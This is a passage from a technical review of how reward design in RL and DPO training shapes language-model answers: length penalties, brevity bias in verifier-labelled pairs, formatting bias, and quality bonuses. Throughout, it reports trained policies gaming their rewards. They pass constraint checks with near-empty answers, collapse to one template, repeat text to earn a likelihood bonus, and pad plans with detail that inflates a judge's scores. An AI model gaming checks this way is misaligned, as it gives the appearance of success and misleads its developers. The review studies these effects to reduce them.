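from the reward of a response with $L$ tokens. Below the budget this term is a bonus, and it drove the policy towards extremely short responses. They replaced it with a cost that is zero for any response within the budget and rises only beyond it. The weight $\lambda$ goes up when the average length exceeds the budget and down when it does not. If the policy stays within the budget for long enough, the weight reaches zero and only the task reward remains.

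A high weight $\lambda$ on the length penalty can still make a correct answer score lower than a wrong one. If the budget is 2,000 tokens and a correct answer runs to the maximum length of 4,000, its penalty is 1 × $\lambda$. At $\lambda$ = 1.5 it scores −0.5, while a short wrong answer scores 0. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prevent this by capping the weight at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, which is 1 in this example.

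Two small reasoning models trained this way were tested on four maths benchmarks. The first model's average answer length fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while its accuracy fell only slightly, from 51.1% to 50.3%. The second model's fell from 9,940 tokens to 2,914, and its accuracy dropped by about two points. Ordinary GRPO with the same limit on output length also shortened the answers, to 3,484 and 4,892 tokens respectively, so the penalty accounts for only part of the reduction. The benchmarks check final answers, so they don't measure whether the shorter solutions are still easy to follow.

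Xin and colleagues instead used a length reward that peaks at a chosen fraction of the maximum length and falls off on both sides. A response in the wrong format can never earn a positive total. With the peak at half the maximum, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average accuracy of 56.8%, compared with 53.0% from rewarding correct answers, although more than half of that lead comes from solving two extra problems on a 30-problem competition. Peaks between 0.4 and 0.8 of the maximum gave similar results. With the peak at 0.1, answers shrank throughout training, and with the peak at the maximum, they quickly grew until the limit cut them off.

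### One diagram for every business

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes a case that closely resembles the empty template in the worked example. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn a written description of a business process into a diagram of its tasks, decisions and events. Programs scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (how well it follows 16 rules of the notation), readability (higher for small, simple diagrams) and fidelity (how closely it matches a reference diagram). The reward was a weighted average of the three scores, but in most runs an invalid diagram received a reward of −1 instead.

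The table shows five of the runs. All but one started from a model that had first learned from example diagrams.

| Run | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, triple weight on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama, equal weights, no example diagrams | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 |
| Qwen, equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
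| Qwen, equal weights, invalid diagrams score 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |

Tripling the weight on syntax made Llama's syntax much worse. Without the penalty for invalid diagrams, Qwen drew practically the same simple structure for every process, however complicated the description, and its syntax scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002. The structure followed about 12 of the 16 rules and was very easy to read because it contained so little. The fidelity score hardly fell, perhaps because the labels could still match the description.

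Neither collapse maximized the reward. Under the syntax-heavy formula, Llama's valid diagrams from that run score 0.68 on average, while those from the equal-weight run score 0.86. Qwen's template averages about 0.75 per prompt when invalid diagrams count as 0, and the more varied policy averages 0.76. The reward changes therefore did not make these outcomes optimal in the way that a large format bonus can. The training runs got stuck in them, probably because they sampled only four outputs per prompt and near-identical outputs gave almost no training signal.

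Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default. They also argue that the penalty protects variety, because different descriptions need different structures to be valid. The template counts against that argument, since it was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions. Chance may also have played a part. The team ran the equal-weight reward twice, using two separate programs that compute the same number, and Llama's syntax score was 0.869 in one run and 0.926 in the other. A difference of that size between two weightings would mean little, but the collapse to 0.662 is far larger. Llama also got almost the same three scores under equal weights when it had not seen example diagrams, so extra weight on syntax is only one way to produce them.

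## Does preference optimisation have the same side effects?

DPO can use the same verifiers as GRPO, but it learns from fixed pairs of responses instead of scoring new rollouts. It usually makes answers longer when people or judge models pick the better response in each pair. Pairs labelled by a verifier can strongly favour short answers, but there is little evidence on whether training on them with DPO shortens the model's answers.

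### The reward inside the loss

DPO starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$v(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z$$

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward. The part of that reward that depends on the response is the policy's implicit reward. Like the log-probability of a response, it is a sum over tokens:

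$$\hat r_\theta(y)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_c)-\hat r_\theta(y_r)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards (the margin) into the probability that the chosen response is preferred. A larger margin means a smaller loss. The constant $Z$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

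Length affects the margin because a longer response adds more terms to the sum. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and training makes every token in both 2% more probable. The implicit rewards rise by about 0.40 and 0.10, so the margin grows by 0.30, even though the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. If the short response was chosen, the same change shrinks the margin by 0.30, and making every token 2% less probable increases it by about 0.30.

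*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, removes this effect by averaging over tokens instead of summing. But the average does not follow from the derivation, so the choice resembles the one between GRPO's division by length and the plain policy-gradient formula.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trace the problem to the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities. The ratio of their sizes is

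$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal L/\partial\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}$$

Long responses have much lower probabilities than short ones, because each token multiplies the probability by another factor below 1. Researchers have therefore concluded that DPO mainly makes the chosen response more likely when it is the longer of the two, and mainly makes the rejected response less likely when that one is longer. In the second case, the short chosen response does not necessarily become more likely.

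This argument is weaker than it seems, because the two derivatives are equal in size when taken with respect to the log-probabilities, which appear in the parameter update. Each token gets a weight of the same size, upward in the chosen response and downward in the rejected one. A 300-token response therefore has six times the total weight of a 50-token one, and when the rejected response is much longer than the chosen one, most of the pair's weight goes toward making the rejected tokens less likely.

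### Longer answers from human preferences

It was already clear in 2024 that direct preference optimisation (DPO) lengthens answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on human judgments of dialogue and summaries. In the dialogue data, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. Liu, Bai and colleagues ran DPO on six models from three families, and the models' AlpacaEval 2 answers became 8% to 41% longer.

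Answers can become longer than those in the training data because the implicit reward correlates with length more strongly on new text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), drawing on Park and colleagues' results, notes that this correlation is weak on the training distribution but substantial on responses the trained policy writes itself.

Newer experiments still find the effect. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used 30,847 judgments from 227 annotators. The annotators preferred the longer response about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The table shows the average answer length in tokens before training, after DPO, and after three versions of DPO that try to correct for length.

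| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 311 | 421 | 341 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 | 317 | 383 | 344 |

Park and colleagues' R-DPO adds $\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)$ to the margin. If the chosen response is longer, this term supplies part of the margin, so the policy learns less from the pair. BA-DPO is similar but estimates the annotators' bias from the data. SamPO samples from the token terms to reduce the influence of length, but models trained with it gave longer answers than those trained with DPO.

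R-DPO came closest to the original length but overcorrected. On new pairs whose responses differed greatly in length, its implicit reward favoured the shorter one. At the strength Park and colleagues published, answers fell to 138 tokens and used more Markdown (the markup for bold text, headings and lists) than after ordinary DPO. So preference optimisation can also produce very short answers when a length correction is too strong.

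The annotators preferred Markdown about as strongly as they preferred longer responses, but DPO barely changed how often the models used Markdown. This fits the idea that DPO is especially sensitive to length because it sums over tokens, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

DPO does not always lengthen answers, because the effect depends largely on who or what labels the pairs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models penalise verbosity and can prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one. Developers can also filter the data. A significant share of the unfiltered pairs for *Olmo 3* had a longer chosen response, so the Allen Institute for AI applied length control during DPO. This made the Instruct model's answers much shorter and lowered some of its benchmark scores, but the model performed better after later reinforcement learning.

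### The hidden preference in verified pairs

A verifier can easily create the opposite preference. In the earlier rule-breaking example, with answers of 50 or 300 tokens, about 76% of the passing answers were short, but only 9% of the failing ones are. If a developer pairs a random passing answer with a random failing one, the pairs look like this:

| Chosen | Rejected | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
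| short | long | 68% |
| long | long | 22% |
| short | short | 7% |
| long | short | 2% |

The chosen responses average 111 tokens and the rejected ones 276. When the two lengths differ, the shorter response was chosen 97% of the time, even though nobody asked for brevity and the verifier didn't measure it. This is a much stronger length preference than that of Ferrara and colleagues' annotators, who preferred the longer answer 73% of the time.

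The pairs also contain nothing to correct it, because they never compare two passing answers. No pair shows that a full guide to descaling without commas is better than "Boil vinegar then rinse." But a pair can easily favour that four-word answer over an excellent guide with one comma. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that DPO can harm a model's abilities on responses similar to the rejected ones, and most of the rejected responses here are full answers.

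If the implicit reward matched the verifier exactly, DPO would have the same ideal policy as RLVR, and with a weak penalty about 76% of its answers would be short. The result could be worse, because length predicts the winner so well in these pairs that the policy can remove most of the loss by favouring short answers, whether or not they pass.

With verified pairs, the loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, because the passing answer is always labelled as preferred, although each pair's influence on the policy fades. By contrast, if annotators prefer the longer response 73% of the time, the loss on those pairs is lowest at a margin of about 1 and rises beyond that.

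*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) deliberately trains a preference for brevity. It samples two answers to each question and always chooses the shorter one, even if it is wrong. It then trains on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses average log-probabilities and no reference policy. A developer who pairs passing answers with failing ones may produce similar data by accident.

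Verified pairs can also train a policy against some of the constraints in a prompt. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a prompt with six constraints, A to F. One response satisfies A, B, C and D, and the other satisfies D, E and F. If the first is chosen because it passes more checks, the pair also trains the policy against satisfying E and F. The paper's remedy is to reverse each constraint in the prompt that the chosen response breaks, so that the response satisfies the whole prompt. For example, a limit of fewer than 200 words might become a minimum of 200.

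A stricter rule, which accepts a response as chosen only if it passes every check, avoids giving the model mixed signals about the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues use this rule, as does *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), where a language model writes a separate verifier for each constraint. However, the rule also strengthens the preference for brevity, because few long answers pass every check.

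### Pairs from several models

The example assumes that one model wrote all the answers. Pairs that combine answers from different models can favour long answers instead, if the models that follow constraints best also write longer answers.

Suppose a strong model writes 300-token answers and breaks a rule with 0.2% of its tokens, while a weak model writes 100-token answers and breaks a rule with 2% of its tokens. The strong model passes 55% of the time and the weak one 13%. With equal numbers of answers from each, the chosen responses average 261 tokens and the rejected ones 168. The preference reverses to favour longer answers when the ratio of the weak model's error rate to the strong model's is greater than the ratio of the strong model's answer length to the weak model's. Here the first ratio is ten and the second is three.

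Pyatkin and colleagues built their preference pairs from five models' responses. The share of responses that met every constraint ranged from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 26% for a 72B Qwen model. If each model contributed equally, the three models with at least 70 billion parameters wrote about four-fifths of the passing responses but only 56% of the failing ones. DPO on these pairs would therefore teach the policy to write more like the large models. Whether that would make its answers longer depends on how long each model's responses typically are, which the paper does not report.

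How strongly preference pairs favour short answers also depends on the prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models passed the same easy prompts and failed the same hard ones. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% had only one constraint to meet and 2% had five. Brevity helps less when the constraints are easy, so pairs drawn mostly from easy prompts would favour short answers less than pairs drawn from the full set.

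The labelling method also affects answer length when the pool of responses stays the same. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4o with DPO on pairs where the larger model's response was always labelled as preferred. The model trained on GPT-4o's judgments wrote answers about 200 characters longer.

### DPO and GRPO on the same constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO on 31,751 verified pairs with GRPO on the same prompts and constraints, starting from two Tülu 3 checkpoints.

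| Starting checkpoint | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | none | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| After ordinary DPO | none | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO did much better than DPO on IFEval. From the second checkpoint, DPO on the verified pairs slightly lowered the score. On IFBench's unfamiliar constraints, the gap was small, about four prompts out of 300 from the second checkpoint.

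Pyatkin and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 5 in their DPO runs. *Limite 1B* uses the same value with rewards averaged over tokens, while Liu, Bai and colleagues used 0.1 with summed rewards. If Pyatkin and colleagues also averaged over tokens, their runs would have been less sensitive to length than standard DPO.

Guo and colleagues also found no benefit from DPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.64% on IFEval before training and 71.53% after DPO, compared with 83.73% after GRPO with their check on the user's intent. An iterative version of DPO, which generated new responses in eight rounds, ended at 72.64%, the same score as before training. The team had chosen difficult prompts, and even with 64 responses to each one, only 20.22% of the prompts gave a usable pair. In the iterative version, 17.63% did.

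Ordinary fine-tuning on the passing responses could use 40.33% of the prompts, but the score was still only 72.09%, so a shortage of pairs probably isn't the whole explanation.

Experiments on maths suggest that outdated responses are a large part of the problem. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a verifier that checked final answers. For DPO, they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the model scored 47.4% before training, 53.7% after DPO on pairs generated in advance, and 58.1% after GRPO. DPO reached 58.7% when they generated new pairs from the current policy at every step. Updating the policy that generated the responses only every 100 steps worked just as well.

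Online DPO uses a different loss from GRPO but has the same feedback loop. If short answers start to win, the policy writes more of them, and they fill the next batch of pairs. Ordinary DPO trains on fixed pairs and has no such loop, which may protect it from the most extreme collapses. Its results on constraints may therefore not carry over to online DPO.

### Formatting habits

Human preference data contains hidden preferences about formatting as well as length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted how often bold text appeared in several datasets. In votes by users of a chatbot comparison site, 7.6% of the preferred responses had bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. In AlpacaEval comparisons, where GPT-4 was the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Given pairs of responses that differed only in bold text, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version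 89.5% of the time. In some cases, bold text led GPT-4 to choose the response with worse content.

A few biased pairs are enough to teach a reward model to prefer bold text or lists. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with either format from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which only the chosen response had the format.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
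|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.7% with bold | 88.0% | |
| 0.7% with lists | | 77.5% |

An unbiased reward model would score 50%. The team used reward models like these to label a policy's own responses, then trained the policy with DPO on the best and worst of each set of five. This made bold text and lists more common, even with the reward model that was trained without biased pairs.

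Zhang and colleagues then compared training methods, using a reward model whose training data contained 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. With the same number of prompts, PPO and iterative DPO increased the use of both formats more than DPO on a fixed set of pairs did. The iterative version was about as biased after its first 20,000 prompts as the fixed version was after 60,000. Its bias then kept growing, because each round produced new responses that could exploit the reward model's bias towards these formats.

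These runs added formatting and did not measure whether content disappeared, but they show how little data it takes to create a side effect. In a set of verified pairs, every chosen response has the property the verifier checks, and most may also share an unmeasured property such as brevity.

### Has anyone measured the shortening?

No published study appears to have measured how much content models omit after DPO on preference pairs from constraint verifiers. Pyatkin et al. and Guo et al. report constraint scores for their DPO models, but not answer lengths or quality ratings. T-Tech measured length in its production run and found that DPO made answers longer. Shortening of answers is therefore well documented for policy-gradient training, but mostly inferred for DPO.

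The closest direct evidence is from Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs. When they trained with online DPO and a fixed reference policy, response length could collapse, and the rate of correct answers fell with it. Faster training also raised the risk of collapse. They suspect that the policy's responses had split into a very short group and a very long one, as in the rule-breaking example. When they regularly updated the reference policy to match the current one, average length stayed stable. These runs rewarded correct final answers, so they show that DPO on verified pairs can shorten responses, but not how often this would happen with constraints.

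In the online maths runs, the policy's next-token choices became much more predictable under both DPO and GRPO, even when the average response length hardly changed.

Yet training on verified maths pairs did no visible harm to open-ended answers. The model's score on Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, rose from 27.8 to 34.9. When Lanchantin and colleagues instead used online DPO with a learned reward model on chatbot requests, the answers grew longer and the Arena-Hard score rose to 50.4, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

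## Which changes to the reward keep the missing content?

A constraint reward is less likely to remove content from answers if it also depends on how well a response answers the request. Researchers have measured this with reward models, judges, the original model's own probabilities and lists of required content. All four kept answers fuller but reduced the gain in constraint satisfaction. The table shows that reduction in percentage points for each method and for a stronger KL penalty.

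| Change | Study | Benchmark | Gain from constraints alone | Gain with the change | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty of 0.05 | Yoon and colleagues | IFBench | 19.2 | 0.8 | none |
| Bonus from a reward model | Pyatkin and colleagues | IFBench | 19.1 | 4.5 | an 8B reward model |
| Judge confirms the request was met | Guo and colleagues | IFEval | about 17 | 11.1 | a 32B judge |
| Bonus for likely answers to the bare request | Yoon and colleagues | IFBench | 18.0 | 7.7 | one more pass through the reference policy |
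| Required content in the prompt and reward | Goldstein and colleagues | IFBench | 16.0 | 0.8 | a 31B judge and new prompts |

The studies used different models and training data, so the table gives only a rough idea of which change reduces the gain least. Some of the passes from constraint-only training were answers like "config", which no user would want, so a smaller gain is not entirely a loss.

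### Changes that ignore content

Two of the studies report different results with the KL penalty, probably in large part because they set it at different strengths. Guo and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005 and found that, without a check on the user's intent, their policy kept falling for trap instructions. Yoon and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.05, which kept the answers of Qwen3-1.7B as good as they had been before training.

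At 0.05, however, the penalty also removed almost all of the gain in constraint satisfaction. It applies to any large move away from the original model, so it discourages full answers without commas as well as empty ones.

Once the reward covers content, the KL penalty can even reduce performance. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans and rewarded them for meeting a rubric, a list of requirements for one task. Removing the KL penalty raised the share of rubric items a 4B model met from 23.3% to 29.7%. They also read the plans to check for reward hacking, and found more specific detail and fewer unsupported claims.

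A more recent idea, negative-only training, keeps the verifier but trains the model only on responses that fail the check. A response with a comma has certainly broken the comma ban, but one without a comma may be a full guide or just four words, so the method doesn't treat a pass as proof of success. In the kettle group of eight, the five failures would keep their advantage of −0.77, and the three passes would get 0 instead of +1.29.

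The short answer still gains probability indirectly, because making failures less likely makes every kind of passing answer more likely. Scoring failures −1 and passes 0 is the same as subtracting a baseline of 1 from an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, so on average the policy still moves towards whatever kind of answer passes most often.

Failure-only training reduces the role of chance, since it doesn't lower the probability of a good answer just because that answer wasn't sampled. But it doesn't distinguish full answers from empty ones, so it cannot restore content that the policy has already stopped writing. Mu and colleagues' failure-only runs don't show how much content it would protect, because they used maths problems and measured accuracy.

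### A quality bonus from a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues proposed the formula that T-Tech later adapted for its corporate model. When a response meets at least one constraint, its reward rises by 1 if a reward model scores it above a threshold and falls by 0.5 otherwise. They used a single threshold of 7, which was close to the reward model's average score over a large set of examples. The table compares the result with their constraint-only run from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint.

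| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward prevented most of the damage to everyday answers. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 1.9 points instead of 12.2. But the model kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The mixed run sampled 8 rollouts per prompt instead of the standard 16, so the reward may not be the only reason the results differ.

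The formula may explain some of the lost compliance. Suppose the verifier reward is the share of constraints that a response meets. A good answer that meets one constraint out of five then earns 1.2, while a thin answer that meets all five earns 0.5. A thin answer that meets only one earns −0.3, which is less than it would earn by meeting none. Once a response meets one constraint, clearing the quality threshold adds more to the reward than meeting all the other constraints.

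A threshold also limits how much content the bonus can protect. If a kettle guide without the warning about the plug already scores above 7, adding the warning earns no extra bonus. T-Tech's version at least sets a separate threshold for each prompt, so a one-line fact and a long explanation don't have to reach the same score.

### A judge that checks the request

Guo and colleagues' method, IntentCheck, has a language model work out what the user wants and decide whether the response provides it. A response earns a reward of 1 if it passes this check and all the others, and 0 otherwise.

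Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained less on IFEval with the check than without it, but its average over 12 tests of general ability hardly changed. Its score on WildBench, another open-ended benchmark, rose from 18.3 to 30.7. However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct graded those answers and was also the judge in training, so the policy may have learned that judge's preferences.

Guo and colleagues say in their introduction that the check cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, but they don't say there which two settings they compared. The higher figure is unlikely to come from their constraint-only run, where the hack rate peaked at 65.74%. It may come from the original model, which would mean that training with the check made the policy less prone to shortcuts than it was at the start. Their comparison of several training runs is better evidence for the check, because the hack rate stayed high in the runs without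 it.

The quality of the judge matters more for general ability than for hacking. A 7B judge reduced the hack rate almost as much as the 32B judge, but when the 7B model judged its own training, its average on the general tests fell by 2.25 points. For softer criteria such as style, the judge normally received a checklist of specific questions. Replacing the checklist with a single question also lowered the IFEval score, from 83.73% to 79.48%.

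The judge ran on eight GPUs, as many as the 7B policy needed for training. Auditing only a sample of the passing answers, as Moya and colleagues did, might reduce the compute the judge needs.

A yes-or-no check on intent can still let content go missing. On FollowBench, which tests several types of constraint, the 7B model's score on content constraints fell from 57.6% to 48.8%, while its score on format constraints rose from 60.7% to 73.3%. The content category is small, so the drop amounts to only about 11 answers, and the 32B model improved slightly. Still, a judge that checks only whether a response fulfils the request gives no extra reward for more useful detail.

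### Rewarding likely answers, within limits

The verifier reward does not measure how likely a response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. Yoon and colleagues restore that information with a method called CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), which needs no judge or reward model.

Before training, the original model writes two reference responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The method then gives the original model the bare request and computes the average log-probability per token of each response. The result for the constrained response, $\ell_0$, is the lower bound, and the result for the unconstrained response, $\ell_1$, is the upper bound. During training, each rollout gets the same measurement, $\ell$, and its reward depends on where it falls:

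$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the share of constraints that the response meets. (A response between the bounds that meets none also earns 0.) Suppose the bounds for the kettle prompt are −1.5 and −0.5, and three rollouts all avoid commas. With invented log-probabilities, the rewards might be:

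| Rollout | Average log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Boil vinegar then rinse." | −4.0 | 1 |
| A full guide without commas | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| One safe phrase, repeated | −0.1 | 0 |

A response below the lower bound gets no bonus because it is a less natural answer to the request than the one the model gave before training. A response above the upper bound is more predictable than the model's ordinary answer, which is often a sign of repetition.

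Averaged over five model settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, while response quality stayed close to its original level (4.51 before, 4.59 after). Constraint-only training raised satisfaction by more than twice as much but lowered quality by about 1.5 points. On prompts where the model passed both before and after training, quality changed by +0.01 points with CALIF and −1.26 with constraint-only training. When the CALIF model was asked to explain the Python function without repeating any word more than five times, it wrote three sentences that scored 7, the same as the original answer.

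The gains also carried over to AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, where CALIF improved 40 of the 45 scores. Constraint-only training had improved 14.

Yoon and colleagues tested each part of the reward on Qwen3-1.7B:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
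| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| Larger bonus for higher likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

Rewarding likelihood directly gave the worst answers, because the policy could earn the bonus by repeating itself. Only 17.7% of the two-token sequences in its responses were unique, down from 71.3% before training. Without the lower bound, even very unlikely answers could earn the bonus, and the policy again wrote short, poor answers.

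Unlike the formula from Pyatkin and colleagues, CALIF puts compliance first. No training prompt had more than five constraints, so each constraint was worth at least 0.2, more than the bonus of 0.1. The bonus can still have a strong effect because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If all eight rollouts for a prompt pass and four also earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the bonus is 0.001 or 1. This may be why every bonus size the team tried in that range preserved quality.

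Fuller answers probably account for much of the drop in constraint satisfaction. The method also assumes that the original model already answers the bare request well, and an answer that is both better and more predictable than that model's own would receive no reward.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a version that instead gives the bonus for a high score from a judge model. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tülu 3 8B scored 5.43 on quality, compared with 5.23 for CALIF, but satisfied fewer constraints (26.89% against 29.78%). Qwen3-4B in thinking mode also had higher quality but satisfied fewer constraints than with CALIF. The judge-based bonus had an advantage on quality because the training judge used the same instructions as the judge in the final evaluation.

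### Scoring what each section must contain

A reward can also require specific content. Goldstein and colleagues built a training set called LIFT-Train, in which the model writes a document from a topic and an outline, with separate requirements for each section. In a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section has to trace the event back to its first official tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. Programs check the last two requirements. A judge model checks the first and is given only that section and that requirement.

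Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward, and the average over all other requirements counts for 90%. The table shows how training changed the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Constraints only (IFTrain) | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

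The median response stayed between 389 and 534 words, so length did not collapse as it did in the constraint-only run, which ended at a median of 18. No sampled response under 30 words scored 0.8 or more. But the model learned little about the constraints in IFEval and IFBench, and its gains on the two outside benchmarks scored by judges are too small to mean much.

The prompts could explain the healthy lengths as easily as the reward, because the model has to write several sections to follow an outline. Goldstein and colleagues tested this with flat prompts, which have no outline and apply every requirement to the whole response, as IFTrain does. Lengths stayed healthy, so the outline was not the reason. However, the control's prompts were still for documents on encyclopedia topics, while IFTrain uses requests from a chatbot. A cleaner test would train on the same flat prompts twice, once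 with the content requirements in the reward and once without them.

Goldstein and colleagues say that a response with perfect formatting and no real content scores almost nothing. Under their scoring rule, this is true of following the outline, but not of the other requirements that a program can check. On a flat prompt with three such requirements and three for content, a response that met only the first three would score 0.5. An empty answer can therefore still score fairly well, but a full one scores higher, and GRPO rewards responses for scoring higher than others to the same prompt.

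The judge is also lenient. On 305 pairs of a requirement and a response labeled by humans, it rejected only 6 of the 227 responses that met their requirement, but it accepted 45 of the 78 that didn't. When it was given the whole document instead of the relevant part, it accepted 68 of the 78. A policy trained for longer might learn to write sections that mention the required topic without explaining it.

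This approach works only for content that someone has thought to list. The omission penalty for radiograph checklists had the same limit, but it was easier to apply because the 12 findings were always the same. For a kettle guide, the list would have to include the proportions, the waiting time and the warning about the plug, and a person or a language model would have to write a new list for every prompt.

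### When the reward makes answers too long

A comma ban favors shorter responses because each extra sentence is another chance to break the rule. Rewarding content with a rubric can have the opposite effect, since extra text may cover more rubric items. If each paragraph of a plan has a 10% chance of covering any given item, five paragraphs cover about 41% of the items on average, and 20 paragraphs cover about 88%.

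Goel and colleagues found early in their work on research plans that the plans became much longer, which they attributed to this effect and to judge models' preference for long text. They then subtracted 1 from the reward of any plan over 750 words, but let the model reason at any length before writing it.

The plans became more complicated despite the limit. For 100 research goals, 25 machine learning experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and found it better at meeting the stated requirements in 77.1%. But they found it clearer in only 43.7% and more feasible in 36.4%.

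The reward came from a frozen copy of the original model, whose scores kept rising throughout training. After about 120 steps, a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer rated some aspects of the plans as improving. It also rated the plans as less and less efficient in cost and effort, while the training judge rated them as more efficient. Later plans had more superfluous details, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. The team used the model from step 100.

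Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, saw a similar change in a 35B model that answers questions about long documents. They first trained it on example answers, then rewarded it for the share of rubric items that a judge marked as met. The table gives the model's accuracy on CL-bench, where an answer must meet every item, and its median lengths in tokens.

| Reward | Accuracy | Reasoning | Answer |
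|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples only) | 22.80% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Share of rubric items met | 24.60% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Half for the share, half for meeting all items | 22.80% | 14,398 | 2,116 |
| Share of items, with a length penalty | 20.91% | 4,012 | 1,754 |

Answers became 72% longer for a gain of 1.8 points. The model also failed rubric items against made-up information about 2% more often, so some of the added text was wrong. The length penalty, which applied to reasoning over 8,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by more than the rubric reward had raised it. It made the reasoning shorter than it was at the start but left the answers longer than they had been. A direct limit on answer length, or an adjustable weight like those in constrained GRPO, might have done less harm.

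A reward can also teach the wrong format. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two 8B models on a mixture of maths, code, translation and conversation, and compared several rewards. With GPT-5 as the judge, average answer length rose by 33% for Llama 3.1 and 37% for Qwen3. Three of the reward models lowered Qwen3's score on GSM8K from 32.0% to zero, but one of those runs also raised Qwen3's score on a harder set of maths problems from 19.8% to 72.6%. That model is unlikely to have forgotten simple arithmetic, so it was probably giving its GSM8K answers in a format that the grader could not parse.

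Researchers chose a different reward for each kind of task when training Qwen3, with verifiers for maths and code. The model reached 95.3% on GSM8K with a reward that checked the final number. The same set of rewards halved the length of Llama's answers, and Llama's conversation rating fell from 69.0 to 63.9.

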